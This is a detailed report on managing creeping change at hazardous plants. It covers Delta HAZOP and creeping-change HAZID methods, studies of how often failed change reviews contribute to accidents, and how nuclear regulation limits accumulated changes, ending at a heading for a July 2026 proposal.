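The first step is to decide whether the plant is suitable, and the IChemE Safety Centre sets out eleven questions for doing so. The plant needs at least one good HAZOP done while it was operating, because a design-stage study cannot include operating experience. The company should have dealt with the earlier study's important recommendations, and should have accurate drawings and a change procedure that works well. If the plant has changed greatly or had a significant incident since the last study, the centre recommends redoing the HAZOP instead.

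The study leader then sets the boundaries, normally the same as those of the earlier HAZOP, and chooses a team. The members have to know that plant very well, because they will be looking for changes that may not be in any change file.

Before the team meets, the leader collects records and compares them with what the earlier study assumed. These are some of the comparisons:

| Record | Compare with | What a difference could mean |
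|---|---|---|
| How often safety devices operate | The number of times a year that the earlier study assumed | The process is running closer to its limits |
| Flows, temperatures and compositions | The design basis | The feed or the way of operating has drifted |
| Maintenance and test results | The intervals and failure rates assumed | A safeguard is less reliable than the study supposed |
| Staffing and competence | The earlier levels | Fewer people can respond properly in an emergency |
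| Local weather | The conditions the designers allowed for | Floods, heat or wind could exceed the design |

The first comparison can reveal a large rise in risk. The centre gives the example of a safety device that the earlier team expected to operate no more than once a year but that operates once a month. If the device fails one time in 100, the expected interval between accidents falls from 100 years to about eight. The device has not deteriorated and could still pass every test.

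At the workshop, plant staff first describe what has changed. The team then checks the earlier recommendations, the list of permanent and temporary changes, and the record of incidents and near misses. It goes line by line through the parts of the drawings that have changed. Finally it works through a checklist of subtler changes, such as longer test intervals, altered control displays, new uses for nearby buildings and new information about the chemicals. It does not apply HAZOP guide words to the whole plant. Afterwards the leader writes a report, and the company tracks each recommendation until someone has dealt with it.

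The IChemE Safety Centre illustrates the method with an imaginary plant that adds chlorine to drinking water. Automatic shutdowns have risen from one a year to about five. After each shutdown, operators found nothing wrong and quickly restarted the plant, so nobody finished investigating. A team reviewing the trend finds that low-flow alarms on the water supply occur at about the same times as the shutdowns. It then learns that the maintenance interval for the pumps' electrical equipment was extended from one year to four seven years earlier, with no change review on record. The team concludes that faults in the electrical supply are probably slowing the pumps.

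The example shows how a team can connect three records kept by different departments. But both the hidden cause and the clues were chosen for the example, so it is not evidence that a real team would have found the cause. Before the workshop, the lead engineer had vouched for the change procedure, and spot checks had found the files in good order. Checking existing files could not have revealed the maintenance change, because it had no file.

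Delta HAZOP reasonably requires good records, because a team can measure a difference reliably only from a sound starting point. But creeping change is probably worst at plants with poor records, and those plants have to redo the whole study. A company that overestimates how well its change procedure works may choose Delta HAZOP when it should not.

The method can also exclude too much. The centre's checklist includes changes to product quality specifications among those a team would typically not review. That saves time at most plants. But at the Altona refinery, where Kerin thought a Delta HAZOP might have helped, the danger was in the product, and a team that followed this exclusion strictly might have left the fuel for someone else to review.

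### The Creeping Change HAZID

A hazard identification study (HAZID) is a team discussion that uses keywords to help people think of hazards. It is broader and less detailed than a HAZOP. After KP4, the Energy Institute, a British professional body, commissioned HSE's laboratory to develop a version for creeping change. *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) describes how the laboratory did this.

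Experts at the laboratory first listed the types of creeping change they knew of and keywords that might bring each to mind. Some types needed a question instead of a word. The researchers grouped these prompts under equipment and infrastructure, the process, the workforce and organisation, and ageing. They added more as participants in the trials suggested them.

Goff and Holroyd recommend studying a whole site or a large section of plant, because a small, simple system may not have changed enough to produce a useful discussion. The team includes specialists from several disciplines, managers who know the company's plans, and operators and maintenance staff who know the actual condition of the equipment. A chairman with some independence from the site leads the discussion, and a scribe records it. Everyone has to be able to speak freely, but it is hard for an operator to describe a forbidden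 shortcut in front of a manager. Goff and Holroyd therefore advise the chairman to set ground rules and assure people of confidentiality at the start.

For each keyword, the team describes what has changed and what problems could follow. The scribe records these along with possible safeguards. If the specialists cannot resolve a problem during the meeting, the team assigns an action or a further study to a named person, with a date and a priority.

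The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) suggests one day for a study, compared with several days or weeks for updating a HAZOP. A CCHAZID study is faster because it screens for neglected areas and leaves most of the analysis for later. The institute intended it to supplement ordinary hazard studies. It is mainly meant to find what the institute calls "unknown knowns", changes that the organisation has overlooked but ought to know about. Often someone on the site knows about these changes but has not been asked.

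### The three pilots

The energy company Centrica hosted three trials:

| Site | Scope | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired power station | Half a day on the whole site, half a day on its steam dump system | The site had changed little, but the steam dump was ageing and giving trouble because operators now used it more often than its designers had intended |
| Onshore gas terminal | One day on a single section | The team found fewer problems than at the other sites, because the company had recently updated the HAZOP, but some recent solutions had caused new problems |
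| Offshore gas storage site | One day on the whole site | Most offshore workers could not attend, but one joined for the afternoon and contributed a great deal of first-hand knowledge |

Goff and Holroyd list most of the specific findings for the three sites together. One safety study had stalled because the person doing it had moved to another job. The designers of some new equipment had taken no advice on how people would use it. The sites struggled to keep their piping and instrument drawings up to date, and needed better succession planning and more training on new systems. They also needed rules for overriding automatic trips when a safeguard was already degraded. Some specific hardware also had faults.

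Most of these are reasons why the company's other defences might be weaker than it believed, and few are accident scenarios of the kind a HAZOP team records. For instance, managers may think someone is answering a question when the study has stalled, and out-of-date drawings undermine every later change review. Comparing an old drawing with a new one would not have revealed the stalled study or the gaps in succession planning.

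In the first two pilots, the team scored some of the problems for how bad the consequences could be and how often they might occur, and multiplied the two scores. Goff and Holroyd dropped this for the third pilot because it had added little value. That is understandable, because it is hard to estimate how many times a year a problem like poor succession planning will cause an accident, or how bad the accident will be. Multiplying two guesses does not make the result more accurate. The team still gave each action a high, medium or low priority, which was enough to decide what to do first.

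None of the pilots included an ordinary hazard study of the same plant, run in parallel for comparison, and a day's discussion among so many experienced people might have found some of the same problems without any keywords. The gas terminal provides the best evidence for the method, because the workshop there found problems that remained after a recent HAZOP update. But any second look at a complicated plant may find something, and the pilot did not test whether another HAZOP would have found as much. The pilots show that a company can carry out the study in a day and get a list of things worth fixing, but they can't show how much creeping change the teams missed.

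### The HSE and E.ON version

HSE returned to the method after the Covid-19 pandemic, during which many plants operated with fewer people on site and postponed some maintenance. *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* (Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of major-hazard sites about this period. Only seven sites replied, and most of them had postponed some inspections. The researchers praised the industry's resilience but acknowledged that some sites may have given the answers they thought HSE wanted.

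The more useful part of the paper describes how E.ON, an energy company, adapted the Creeping Change HAZID for its British power and heating sites. E.ON split the study into two templates because it runs many small sites, and one team often manages several of them. The organisation template covers staff, contractors, software, training, communication and responsibilities, which may affect every site the team manages. The site template covers equipment, leaks, alarms, inspections, ageing and the state of the drawings. To choose where to start, E.ON considered how many modifications and incidents each site had had, how hazardous it was, and where local staff suspected gradual change.

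The study covered the previous five years. Holroyd and colleagues chose this period because people could probably remember it reliably and not too many staff would have left. E.ON plans to repeat the study every five years, so each one will begin roughly where the last ended. It may also send high-risk sites a yearly questionnaire to help decide whether they need a study sooner.

A five-year limit makes sense for a study that depends on memory, but it can miss slower trends. If the Nimrod's fuel leaks rose steadily, for example, the last five years would show an increase from only about 30 to 40 a year, which could easily be chance. A team could guard against this by comparing a few measurements, such as the number of leaks, with the oldest figures the company has.

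One of the changes found in the pilot was to a boiler's fire protection system. Site staff had moved a heat detector further from the boiler because heat from normal use kept setting it off. They had asked the manufacturer, whose advice was based on other customers' sites, where to put it, but nobody had put the move through E.ON's change procedure. The extra distance stopped the false alarms but might also prevent the detector from responding to a real fire. The team rated the risk to people and to the company's finances as high. It recommended that a competent person update the site's fire risk assessment and that someone independent check whether the detector would still work in its new position.

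The manufacturer's advice may have been good. The team found that nobody had properly checked whether the detector would miss a fire, but did not show that it would. Even so, this is a convincing example of what the method can find. The move solved a real problem, staff had taken expert advice, and the fire system presumably gave less trouble afterwards, so nobody had a reason to bring up the move until someone asked about false trips.

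E.ON brought back a form of risk rating. For each problem, the team rated the likelihood that the change would contribute to harm to people, finances or the environment as high, medium or low, and used the ratings to decide which actions to take first. This is simpler than the multiplication that Goff and Holroyd had abandoned. Holroyd and colleagues believed that the workshops also improved communication between managers and site staff, clarified responsibilities and made people more willing to question decisions. These are the impressions of the people who developed and ran the method, and this trial also had no comparison group.

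### Changes that have already been reviewed

In E.ON's version, the team asks how the company managed each change at the time. If a change went through the change procedure, the team assumes the procedure controlled the risks adequately and does not discuss the change further, which limits what the team can find. In the pilot, the team used this rule to pass over an upgrade to the bund, a wall that contains spills, around a combined heat and power unit.

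There are good reasons to skip changes that have already been reviewed. The study is supposed to be quick, and if a site had reviewed 80 changes in five years, spending ten minutes on each would take more than 13 hours. E.ON also audits its change procedure periodically. But an auditor can confirm that staff completed every form without discovering that the reviewers were wrong. Williams had an approved change review for the reboiler valves at Geismar, so a team applying E.ON's rule the following year would have skipped them.

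The rule also leaves most interactions between reviewed changes unexamined. The site template partly makes up for this with two questions, whether there have been many changes and whether they are concentrated in one part of the system. During the pilot, the first question led the team to a waste-heat boiler that had undergone many changes, all of them reviewed. A strict reading of the rule would have required the team to stop there, but the team recommended revalidating the boiler's HAZOP with all the changes included.

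That was a sensible exception, and it shows how a quick study can identify where a slower one is needed. But the prompts work best when the changes are numerous and close together. They could easily miss a single change at each of two distant units that share a flare. E.ON could catch more of these cases without reopening every review if it grouped the reviewed changes by what they share.

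## Evidence on how well change review works

E.ON's rule of skipping reviewed changes makes sense only if reviews usually work. Most of the published evidence comes from accidents. Studies have found poor change review among the causes of anywhere from less than 1 per cent to 80 per cent of the accidents they examined.

### Counting causes

The 80 per cent figure has the weakest support. In *Why Sometimes May be Neglected Management of Change?* (2013), Gambetti, Casalli and Chisari, safety specialists at the Italian oil company Eni, wrote that a study had traced 80 per cent of all large-scale incidents to failures in managing change, but they did not name the study. *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident* (Piong, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites them for the figure, although its own count was much lower.

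Piong and colleagues started with more than 1,000 accidents from 1990 to 2015 and kept the 630 that involved process safety management. Their abstract lists a French accident database as a source, but their method section lists a German one instead. They assigned each accident to the parts of safety management that had failed. Change review came sixth, with 149 of 1,633 (9.1 per cent), while hazard analysis and operating procedures led with almost 18 per cent each. They call the 1,633 "accidents", but the sample had only 630, so these are almost certainly causes, at about 2.6 per accident. If no accident involved more than one failed change, 24 per cent of the 630 accidents involved a failed change.

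Baybutt's *Process Safety Incidents* (2016) records which of 15 common problems appeared in each of 68 completed CSB investigations. Process changes were a problem in 34 per cent of the incidents, and in 39 per cent of the 28 that happened in processes covered by OSHA's rule. That is 23 and 11 incidents, which leaves 12 of the other 40, or 30 per cent. So change was a problem at least as often where the law required a review. With so few incidents the difference could easily be chance, and investigators may also find more fault when they can compare a company's conduct with a legal requirement.

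*Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) examined 79 incidents at chemical manufacturers, using CSB reports and companies' internal investigations. Change review was not among its nine most significant factors. This later result seems to contradict Baybutt, but the ranking used only the top five factors at each of three levels of severity. A factor that came sixth at every level would have scored nothing, so the absence of change review does not show that failures of it were rare.

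The lowest figure comes from eMARS, the European Commission's database of major accidents. In *Practical experience with Management of Change reflecting upon incidents* (2018), Graeme Laughland, a consultant at ABB, searched 891 reports covering 1979 to August 2017 and found four explicitly linked to change review. He found this hard to believe and thought the entries were generally very poor.

The result from the same database is very different if gradual change counts. Gambetti and colleagues cite HSE research that attributed 96 losses of containment between 1980 and 2006 mainly to ageing, such as erosion, corrosion and fatigue. Those 96 made up 30 per cent of the major accidents of that type in the database. A researcher looking for failed change reviews would not normally count a corroded pipe, because corrosion happens without anyone proposing a change to review.

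Manuel, Spruijt and colleagues analysed 375 Dutch incidents from 2004 to 2023 in *Importance of indications of deviations for preventing incidents at Seveso sites* (2025). For each incident, coders identified the barriers that should have prevented it, such as keeping the pressure within limits, and recorded which parts of the company's safety management were involved. Among the barriers that keep a process under normal control, management of change was involved in 14 per cent, hazard identification in 30 per cent and operational control in 65 per cent.

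Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Reports to Insights*, coded 81 accidental releases in the United States between March 2020 and January 2025. Companies had to report these releases, but the CSB published only summaries and did not investigate them fully. For each release, the researchers drew a chain of causes and chose one primary factor, plus any secondary ones. Asset integrity (keeping equipment in sound condition) was the primary factor in 22 releases, human and organisational factors in 19, and operating procedures in 11. Change review was not among the most frequent factors. Some of the 22 asset integrity releases may well have involved creeping change, though equipment can also fail suddenly.

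| Study | Sample | What the percentage measures | Result for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baybutt | 68 US incidents, up to 2016 | Incidents in which process changes were a problem | 34% |
| Piong and colleagues | 630 accidents in several countries, 1990–2015 | Causes assigned to change review | 9.1% |
| Manuel and colleagues | 375 Dutch incidents, 2004–2023 | First-line barriers linked to management of change | 14% |
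| Laughland | 891 European reports, 1979–2017 | Reports explicitly linked to change review | 0.4% |

The first two results are closer than they look, because about 24 per cent of the accidents in Piong's sample may have involved a failed change. Together, they suggest that investigators find fault with how a company handled change in roughly a quarter to a third of serious accidents. The problem is therefore common, but the proportion is far below 80 per cent.

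Neither study found an improvement over time. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents*, a summary of Baybutt's analysis, reports that incidents involved an average of five problems and as many as 13, and that virtually all the problems seemed likely to continue. But a problem can contribute to the same share of accidents while the total number of accidents falls, so a flat trend does not show that companies have learned nothing.

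### Missing reviews, missed hazards and dangerous combinations

Change review can fail because nobody reviews a change, because the reviewers miss a hazard, or because they correctly approve several changes that are dangerous only together. Better-trained reviewers would not help a company that skips reviews, which needs better discipline or a wider definition of a change. A company could also enforce its procedure perfectly and still miss a dangerous combination.

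The accident studies mostly do not separate these failures. Wang and colleagues put having no procedure, not using it and having an inadequate one into a single category. Piong and colleagues instead sorted their 149 cases by type of change. Of these, 68 were changes that someone had requested, often to raise production or improve quality, 46 were made after a breakdown, 15 were temporary, 12 were administrative and 8 were organisational. They found that companies in a hurry to restart after a breakdown often bypassed the change procedure or simplified the risk assessment, but they did not count how many did each.

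Laughland concluded that nobody had used a change procedure in any of the four eMARS cases. In one, a company had changed a process many times without review before an oxygen explosion killed an electrician. Another case is less clear because the entry describes badly tightened bolts on a reinstalled valve, which sounds more like a maintenance error. Four cases out of 891 are too few to show what share of failures consist of missing reviews.

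A clearer example from the Dutch incidents is a leak of oleum, a very strong form of sulphuric acid, from a carbon steel pipe. A thin layer of iron sulphate protected the steel. As demand grew, the company pumped the oleum faster, until the flow became turbulent and wore the layer away. About 250 kg leaked out, and almost 1,700 workers had to take shelter. According to Manuel and colleagues, nobody had recognised the higher speed as a change that needed review. The site had a similar leak five years earlier, but nobody had traced it to the flow.

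The physics makes this kind of change easy to miss. Whether flow in a pipe is smooth or turbulent depends on the Reynolds number,

Re = *ρvD*/*μ*,

where *ρ* is the liquid's density, *v* its speed, *D* the pipe's diameter and *μ* the liquid's viscosity. Flow usually becomes turbulent somewhere above about 2,000. If a pipe starts at 1,500 and its operators raise the speed by 5 per cent at a time, the number passes 2,000 at the sixth increase. The first five increases leave the flow smooth, so the company's experience of them gives no warning about the sixth.

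In another Dutch incident, a company replaced heat exchangers because their flanges kept leaking. It tested the new ones, but nobody considered the large temperature differences during a restart after maintenance. These stressed the flanges, which leaked a flammable mixture hot enough to ignite immediately. Manuel and colleagues do not record whether the company's check of the replacement was a formal change review.

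Baybutt found deficiencies in every hazard analysis that a company had carried out before an incident. The sample consisted entirely of accidents, so this result was likely whether or not missed hazards are very common. If a team identifies a hazard and the company fixes it, there is no accident for the CSB to investigate.

None of these studies has a category for accidents in which each change was soundly reviewed but the combination was dangerous. To assign an accident to that category, a coder would have to read the change files as well as the accident summary and judge that each review was reasonable. A Dutch case of chlorine poisoning is hard to classify in this way. The site had kept the wastewater from its acid and alkaline scrubbers separate, but after some changes both streams ran into the same tank and produced chlorine, which collected in the pit around the tank and made a contractor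 unwell. The company had decided that the changes were too small for its change procedure, so it did not review them. Whether separate reviews would have found the reaction depends on how far each reviewer would have traced the pipes. The contamination at Altona is a better example of changes that were manageable one at a time.

The French government's accident database, ARIA (2019), includes cases that fit none of the three categories well. In one type, a chemical intermediate heats itself when a plant holds it for longer than usual over a holiday. Most companies would not treat a longer weekend as a change that needs review.

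### Inspections and audits

Inspectors can find poor change review before it causes an accident. After the Texas City explosion, OSHA ran a special inspection programme at American refineries from 2007 to 2011. OSHA spent about 1,000 hours on each refinery, compared with 25 on an average inspection. Laughland gives the refinery results, and Wang and colleagues give those for chemical manufacturers from 2010 to August 2020:

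| Part of the process safety rule | Refinery citations | Chemical industry citations |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical integrity | 198 (19.5%) | 615 (20.4%) |
| Process safety information | 177 (17.4%) | 594 (19.7%) |
| Operating procedures | 174 (17.1%) | 521 (17.3%) |
| Process hazard analysis | 168 (16.5%) | 542 (17.9%) |
| Management of change | 92 (9.0%) | 224 (7.4%) |

Management of change came fifth in both. Inspectors found an average of 11.2 violations per refinery inspection, so 9 per cent is about one management of change violation per inspection, although some refineries may have had several and others none.

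These figures do not show that companies comply better with the change rule than with the rules above it. An inspector can see a corroded pipe or an outdated procedure, but must notice that something has changed before finding that a review is missing. Other violations also affect change review, such as the missing or incorrect piping and instrument drawings for which refineries received 37 citations.

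Of the 92 refinery citations, 39 were for failing to establish or implement a change procedure, the fourth most frequently cited provision in the process safety rule. The other 53 concerned the rest of the rule's paragraph on managing change, which includes what a review must consider and whom the company must train. This is the best available evidence that missing reviews are common at sites that have not recently had an accident. However, "establish or implement" covers both refineries that had no procedure and those that had one but did not follow it.

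Audits give more detail about why procedures fail, but few numbers. Laughland describes ABB's findings at five sites: a gas terminal, a refinery, a power station and two chemical plants. At four of the five, the auditors recommended better tracking of changes or the resulting actions. At three, they found weak control of temporary changes, such as no time limit. They also advised one chemical plant to review its open changes regularly, so that temporary changes would not pass their end dates and staff would not carry out unapproved ones. Most of the sites had asked for an audit or had one after their insurers raised concerns, so they may not be typical.

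Staff at the sites ABB visited complained that change procedures were bureaucratic and needed signatures from too many departments. Laughland thought companies might have added signatories because they had lost experienced people and did not trust the remaining reviewers to be thorough enough. But each extra signature gives people another reason to avoid the procedure. Paper forms also got lost between offices.

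The only measured backlog in these studies comes from a company that Laughland mentions, which cut its uncompleted change reviews from 120 to zero in 2007. This may not be a real improvement, because a company can also clear a backlog by closing files too easily, as Williams did at Geismar.

Gambetti and colleagues list more informative measurements, including staff hours per review, the share of temporary changes still in place after their deadlines, and the number of undocumented changes found for each reviewed change. They also suggest comparing the share of senior managers who believe the procedure works with the share of everyday users who do. They do not report results for any of these measures.

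They do repeat an estimate, again without naming the study, that every 1,000 work orders include 50 to 100 changes that need review, of which 5 to 10 could be high risk. If that is roughly right, a low error rate in sorting work orders can leave many changes unreviewed. For example, if a plant issues 10,000 work orders a year and correctly sends 750 for change review, but staff wrongly class 2 per cent of the remaining 9,250 as repairs or replacements in kind, 185 changes go unreviewed. That is about a fifth of the plant's changes, even though staff classified 98 per cent of the work orders correctly. An auditor could estimate the number of unreviewed changes by checking a random sample of a few hundred work orders, and ABB advised the power station to check its work orders in a similar way.

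### Why accident counts cannot show whether reviews work

To know whether reviews prevent accidents, a researcher needs to know how many changes companies made as well as how many went wrong. Suppose a group of plants makes 10,000 changes and reviews 9,500 of them. Six of the reviewed changes and four of the others lead to accidents. The accident rate is about 0.06 per cent for the reviewed changes and 0.8 per cent for the others, more than 12 times as high. Someone who looked only at the accidents would miss this difference and might think reviews were useless, because most of the changes that led to accidents had been reviewed.

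A lower incident rate for reviewed changes would not prove that the reviews made the difference. People may skip the review when they are rushed, short of staff or working at night, and those conditions make mistakes more likely anyway. Reviewers also see many changes that were never dangerous, which lowers the rate for reviewed changes.

Hindsight biases the evidence in the opposite direction, by making missing reviews seem more important than they were. Le Coze (2011), of the French industrial safety institute INERIS, wrote that changes always seem to play an important part in accident reports, but that it is much harder to predict which of them will combine. Plants change all the time, so an investigator who works backwards from an explosion will nearly always find changes.

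Missing reviews can turn up often in accident investigations even if reviews have no effect. If a fifth of all changes go unreviewed and an investigator finds five changes connected with an accident, the chance that at least one of them had no review is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, even when the lack of review played no part in the accident. A researcher could correct for this by checking whether missing reviews are less common at similar plants that have not had accidents. OSHA's refinery programme came close to providing such a comparison, but citations do not show what fraction of changes lacked a review.

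The US National Academies warn that hindsight bias is especially serious when an investigation considers only the accident itself, perhaps for litigation or discipline. They also note that assessments made before an accident can be too optimistic about its probability. Change reviewers usually work with such assessments, so the success rate they report for themselves may also be unreliable.

When a change review prevents an accident, there is no accident report to study, but the change files can contain evidence of what the review caught. If a reviewer amends a design because it would have blocked a relief valve, the form should record it. Independent engineers could read a random sample of old files and judge how many amendments removed a serious hazard. They would have to guess whether someone would have noticed the problem later anyway, but they would at least be counting something that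 reviews had achieved.

### Testing reviewers with planted changes

A trial that measured accidents directly would take too long. If a company has 30 sites and each has a serious accident once in 100 years on average, it can expect only 1.5 accidents in five years, too few to compare two ways of reviewing changes. A more practical trial would test whether reviewers can find deliberately planted hazards.

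The organisers could write 40 change requests for a real or imaginary plant and include ten pairs that are dangerous only in combination, such as two projects that together overload a shared flare. Specialists who did not write the requests would first confirm that each change in a pair was acceptable alone. The organisers would also add a few changes that were dangerous by themselves, to show whether teams that missed the pairs also missed simpler hazards.

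They would then randomly assign some teams to review the requests one at a time, as usual, and others to do the same with a list of all the changes grouped by the equipment or people they share. With ten teams using each method, each group would have 100 chances to find a dangerous pair. If the teams without the list found 30 and the teams with it found 60, the difference would be too large to be luck, unless a few unusually good or bad teams accounted for most of it.

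The organisers would also have to count false alarms, because a team could find every dangerous pair by objecting to all 780 pairs. A team that wrongly objected to only 2 per cent of the 770 harmless pairs would raise about 15 false alarms, more than the 10 real hazards. Engineers at a working plant would soon stop taking such objections seriously.

None of these accident and audit studies included an exercise of this kind. The trials of the Creeping Change HAZID came closer, but the researchers did not plant anything for the teams to find.

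Reviewers would probably do better in such a test than in ordinary work. People who know they are being tested read more carefully, and the organisers can plant only combinations they have thought of. A company could reduce the first problem by occasionally adding a planted request to its normal queue, provided someone outside the review team withdrew it before anyone could carry it out. It could reduce the second by using real sequences of changes from little-known accidents, with the outcomes removed.

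## Limits on accumulated change in nuclear power, aviation and medical devices

American process safety law requires a company to review each change to a plant but does not limit how far the changes together may move the plant from its original design. Regulators of nuclear reactors, aircraft and medical devices have had to set such limits because they approve a design before anyone uses it and must define how much its owner or maker can change before the approval stops applying.

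| Industry | Test | Baseline | Treatment of accumulated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Would the change meet any of eight criteria, such as a more than minimal increase in accident frequency? | The plant as it now is | Fixed limits on doses and barriers, but no numerical limit on frequency |
| Aviation | Is the change significant enough that the aircraft must meet current standards? | The design as it was when its standards were last updated | The regulator adds up earlier relevant changes |
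| Medical devices | Could the change significantly affect safety or effectiveness? | The device as last cleared | The maker considers all changes since then |

### The eight criteria for nuclear plants

To get a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a company submits a final safety analysis report. This describes the reactor, the accidents it must withstand, and the calculations showing that it can. The company then has to keep the report up to date.

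Section 50.59 of the NRC's rules, which appears in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, allows the company to change the plant or its procedures without a licence amendment if the change leaves the operating limits in the licence alone and meets none of eight criteria. The company needs approval first if the change would:

- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident the report covers
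- more than minimally increase the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions
- more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident
- more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction
- make possible a type of accident the report does not cover
- make possible a malfunction with a result the report does not cover
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel
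- depart from a method of calculation that the report relies on.

The company must record its reasons in writing and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months.

Before 1999, a company needed approval for a change if the probability of an accident "may be increased" at all. When it introduced the present wording, the NRC (1999) explained that a strict reading of those words had burdened the industry significantly with no clear benefit to safety. It declined to set a numerical limit for a minimal increase in frequency. An increase is more than minimal only if reviewers can discern it and attribute it to the change. To count as minimal, an increase must also leave the accident in its existing frequency class, such as accidents not expected during the plant's life, though staying in the class isn't enough by itself.

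For radiation doses, the NRC did give a number. A change may use up no more than 10 per cent of the margin between the dose currently calculated for an accident and the legal limit. For many accidents, the resulting dose must also not exceed a lower NRC guideline. In one NRC example, the calculated dose from dropping a fuel assembly is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the thyroid of a person at the site boundary. The legal limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75 rem. The margin to the legal limit is 275 rem, so a single change may add at most 27.5 rem. A change that raised the dose to 65 rem would need approval, even though 65 rem is below the guideline.

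The allowed increase in dose shrinks as the dose nears the limit. If control room operators would receive 4 rem in an accident and their limit is 5 rem, the company may raise that dose by only 0.1 rem without approval.

### How minimal increases add up

The company calculates the 10 per cent from the current dose, and that dose includes the effects of earlier changes. The NRC wrote that proposed changes must be "judged with respect to the existing facility, not the facility as originally described". That is a moving baseline, and its effect on doses is easy to work out. If each change uses its full allowance, 90 per cent of the margin is left each time. For an accident with no separate guideline, starting at 25 rem, the dose after *n* changes is 300 − 275 × 0.9ⁿ:

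| Changes | Calculated dose (rem) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 77.3 |
| 5 | 137.6 |
| 10 | 204.1 |
| 20 | 266.6 |

The dose never reaches 300 rem, but 20 changes use up almost nine-tenths of the margin without NRC approval. Where a guideline exists, it limits the dose much more tightly. For the dropped fuel assembly, the second change could raise the dose only to 75 rem, and any substantial increase after that would need approval.

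The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, objected in a 1999 letter to the agency that the 10 per cent figure lacked sufficient justification, although NRC staff and the industry had agreed on it. The committee also wanted a fuller account of how to manage incremental changes.

A moving baseline can also be stricter than a fixed one. Suppose a company cuts a dose from 50 rem to 25 and later wants to make a change that would raise it to 55. The company needs approval because the increase of 30 rem is more than the 27.5 allowed without it. If the company had never cut the dose, it could have gone from 50 to 55 without approval. Some companies reasonably complained about this when the NRC consulted them, because the rule slightly penalises a company for making its plant safer.

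The limits control accumulated increases in accident frequency less well than increases in dose. The only fixed limit on frequency is the boundary of the frequency class. The classes are wide, so increases too small to discern can add up unnoticed, as they can within the risk bands that hazard study teams use.

A company can revise the baseline to reflect wear as well as deliberate changes. In another of the NRC's examples, a safety report lists emergency pumps as delivering 700 gallons of water a minute, but tests show that they now deliver only 500. The company calculates that 500 is enough to keep every barrier within its limits, so it may leave the pumps as they are and change the report to 500 without a licence amendment. This process requires someone to study the loss of flow, which doesn't happen with most creeping change, but later reviews of the pumps will use 500 as their starting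 point.

The criterion on methods stops companies from regaining lost margin by changing the calculation. For example, when engineers calculate the stress that an earthquake would put on pipes, they assume a value for damping, which describes how quickly the vibration dies away. Raising this value from 0.5 to 2 per cent lowers the calculated stress without altering the pipe. The company needs approval to do this unless the NRC has already approved a method that includes the higher value and the company also adopts all of that method's other assumptions. The NRC noted that without such a rule, a company could revise its analysis and update the safety report so that a later change to the plant no longer needed approval.

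The NRC originally proposed requiring companies to describe how each change affected the probability and consequences of accidents, so that its staff could assess the cumulative effect. Many companies replied that this was burdensome and would make them put numbers on increases they had judged only qualitatively. The NRC agreed that the burden was not justified and dropped the requirement. Companies must still include the effects of every change in the updated safety report, but readers have to work out the cumulative effect from successive editions.

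### The San Onofre steam generators

The best-known failure under section 50.59 involved steam generators that were not replaced in kind. A steam generator transfers heat from the reactor's water, through thousands of thin tubes, to the water that makes steam for the turbines. Southern California Edison replaced the four generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, used a different alloy for the tubes, and lacked the central cylinder that had helped to support the old generators. The company concluded that it could make most of these changes without the NRC's approval.

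A tube began to leak on 31 January 2012, after less than a year of use, and inspectors found unexpected wear on many others. In some places the steam had made neighbouring tubes vibrate and rub against each other. The company closed the plant permanently in June 2013. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency's inspectors for missing shortcomings in the company's section 50.59 evaluation in 2009.

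A licence review might not have found the problem either, because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated how fast the steam would flow.

### Regulatory Guide 1.174

Some companies support a request for approval of a change with an estimate of how it would affect the plant's total risk. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174) explains how to do this. A probabilistic risk assessment models the sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could cause an accident. One of its main results is the core damage frequency, the expected number of times a year that the reactor's fuel would be badly damaged.

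The guide treats an increase of less than 1 accident per million years of operation as very small, and the NRC will normally consider it without a detailed calculation of the plant's total. The NRC will consider an increase of between 1 and 10 if the total is below 100, but will not normally consider an increase above 10. The guide has similar thresholds, ten times as strict, for accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby could get away.

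Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 20 per million years, and each change adds 0.4:

| Changes | Total increase | Core damage frequency | Compared with the original plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 20.4 | 1.02 |
| 25 | 10 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 3 |
| 200 | 80 | 100 | 5 |

Each change is well inside the very small range, but the 26th takes the combined increase past 10, which the NRC would not normally consider in a single proposal. The NRC therefore expects companies to track the cumulative effect of their changes, including effects they can't quantify, and to show that they use risk assessment to find improvements as well as to justify increases. The guide sets no separate numerical limit on the sum of past increases.

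This kind of tracking can also find some dangerous combinations of changes. If the model already includes one change when an engineer adds another, it calculates the risk of both together, even if different departments proposed them years apart, but it can only do this for connections that someone has put in the model.

An increase of 0.4 is far smaller than the uncertainty in a total of 20, but the comparison is still useful because the engineer runs the same model with and without the change, and many of the errors cancel out. The running total is less reliable because engineers also revise the model as they learn more. If a revision lowers the estimate from 30 to 25, the plant is no safer. To separate the effect of plant changes from that of model revisions, the company has to run the revised model on both the old plant and the current one.

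### The proposal of July 2026

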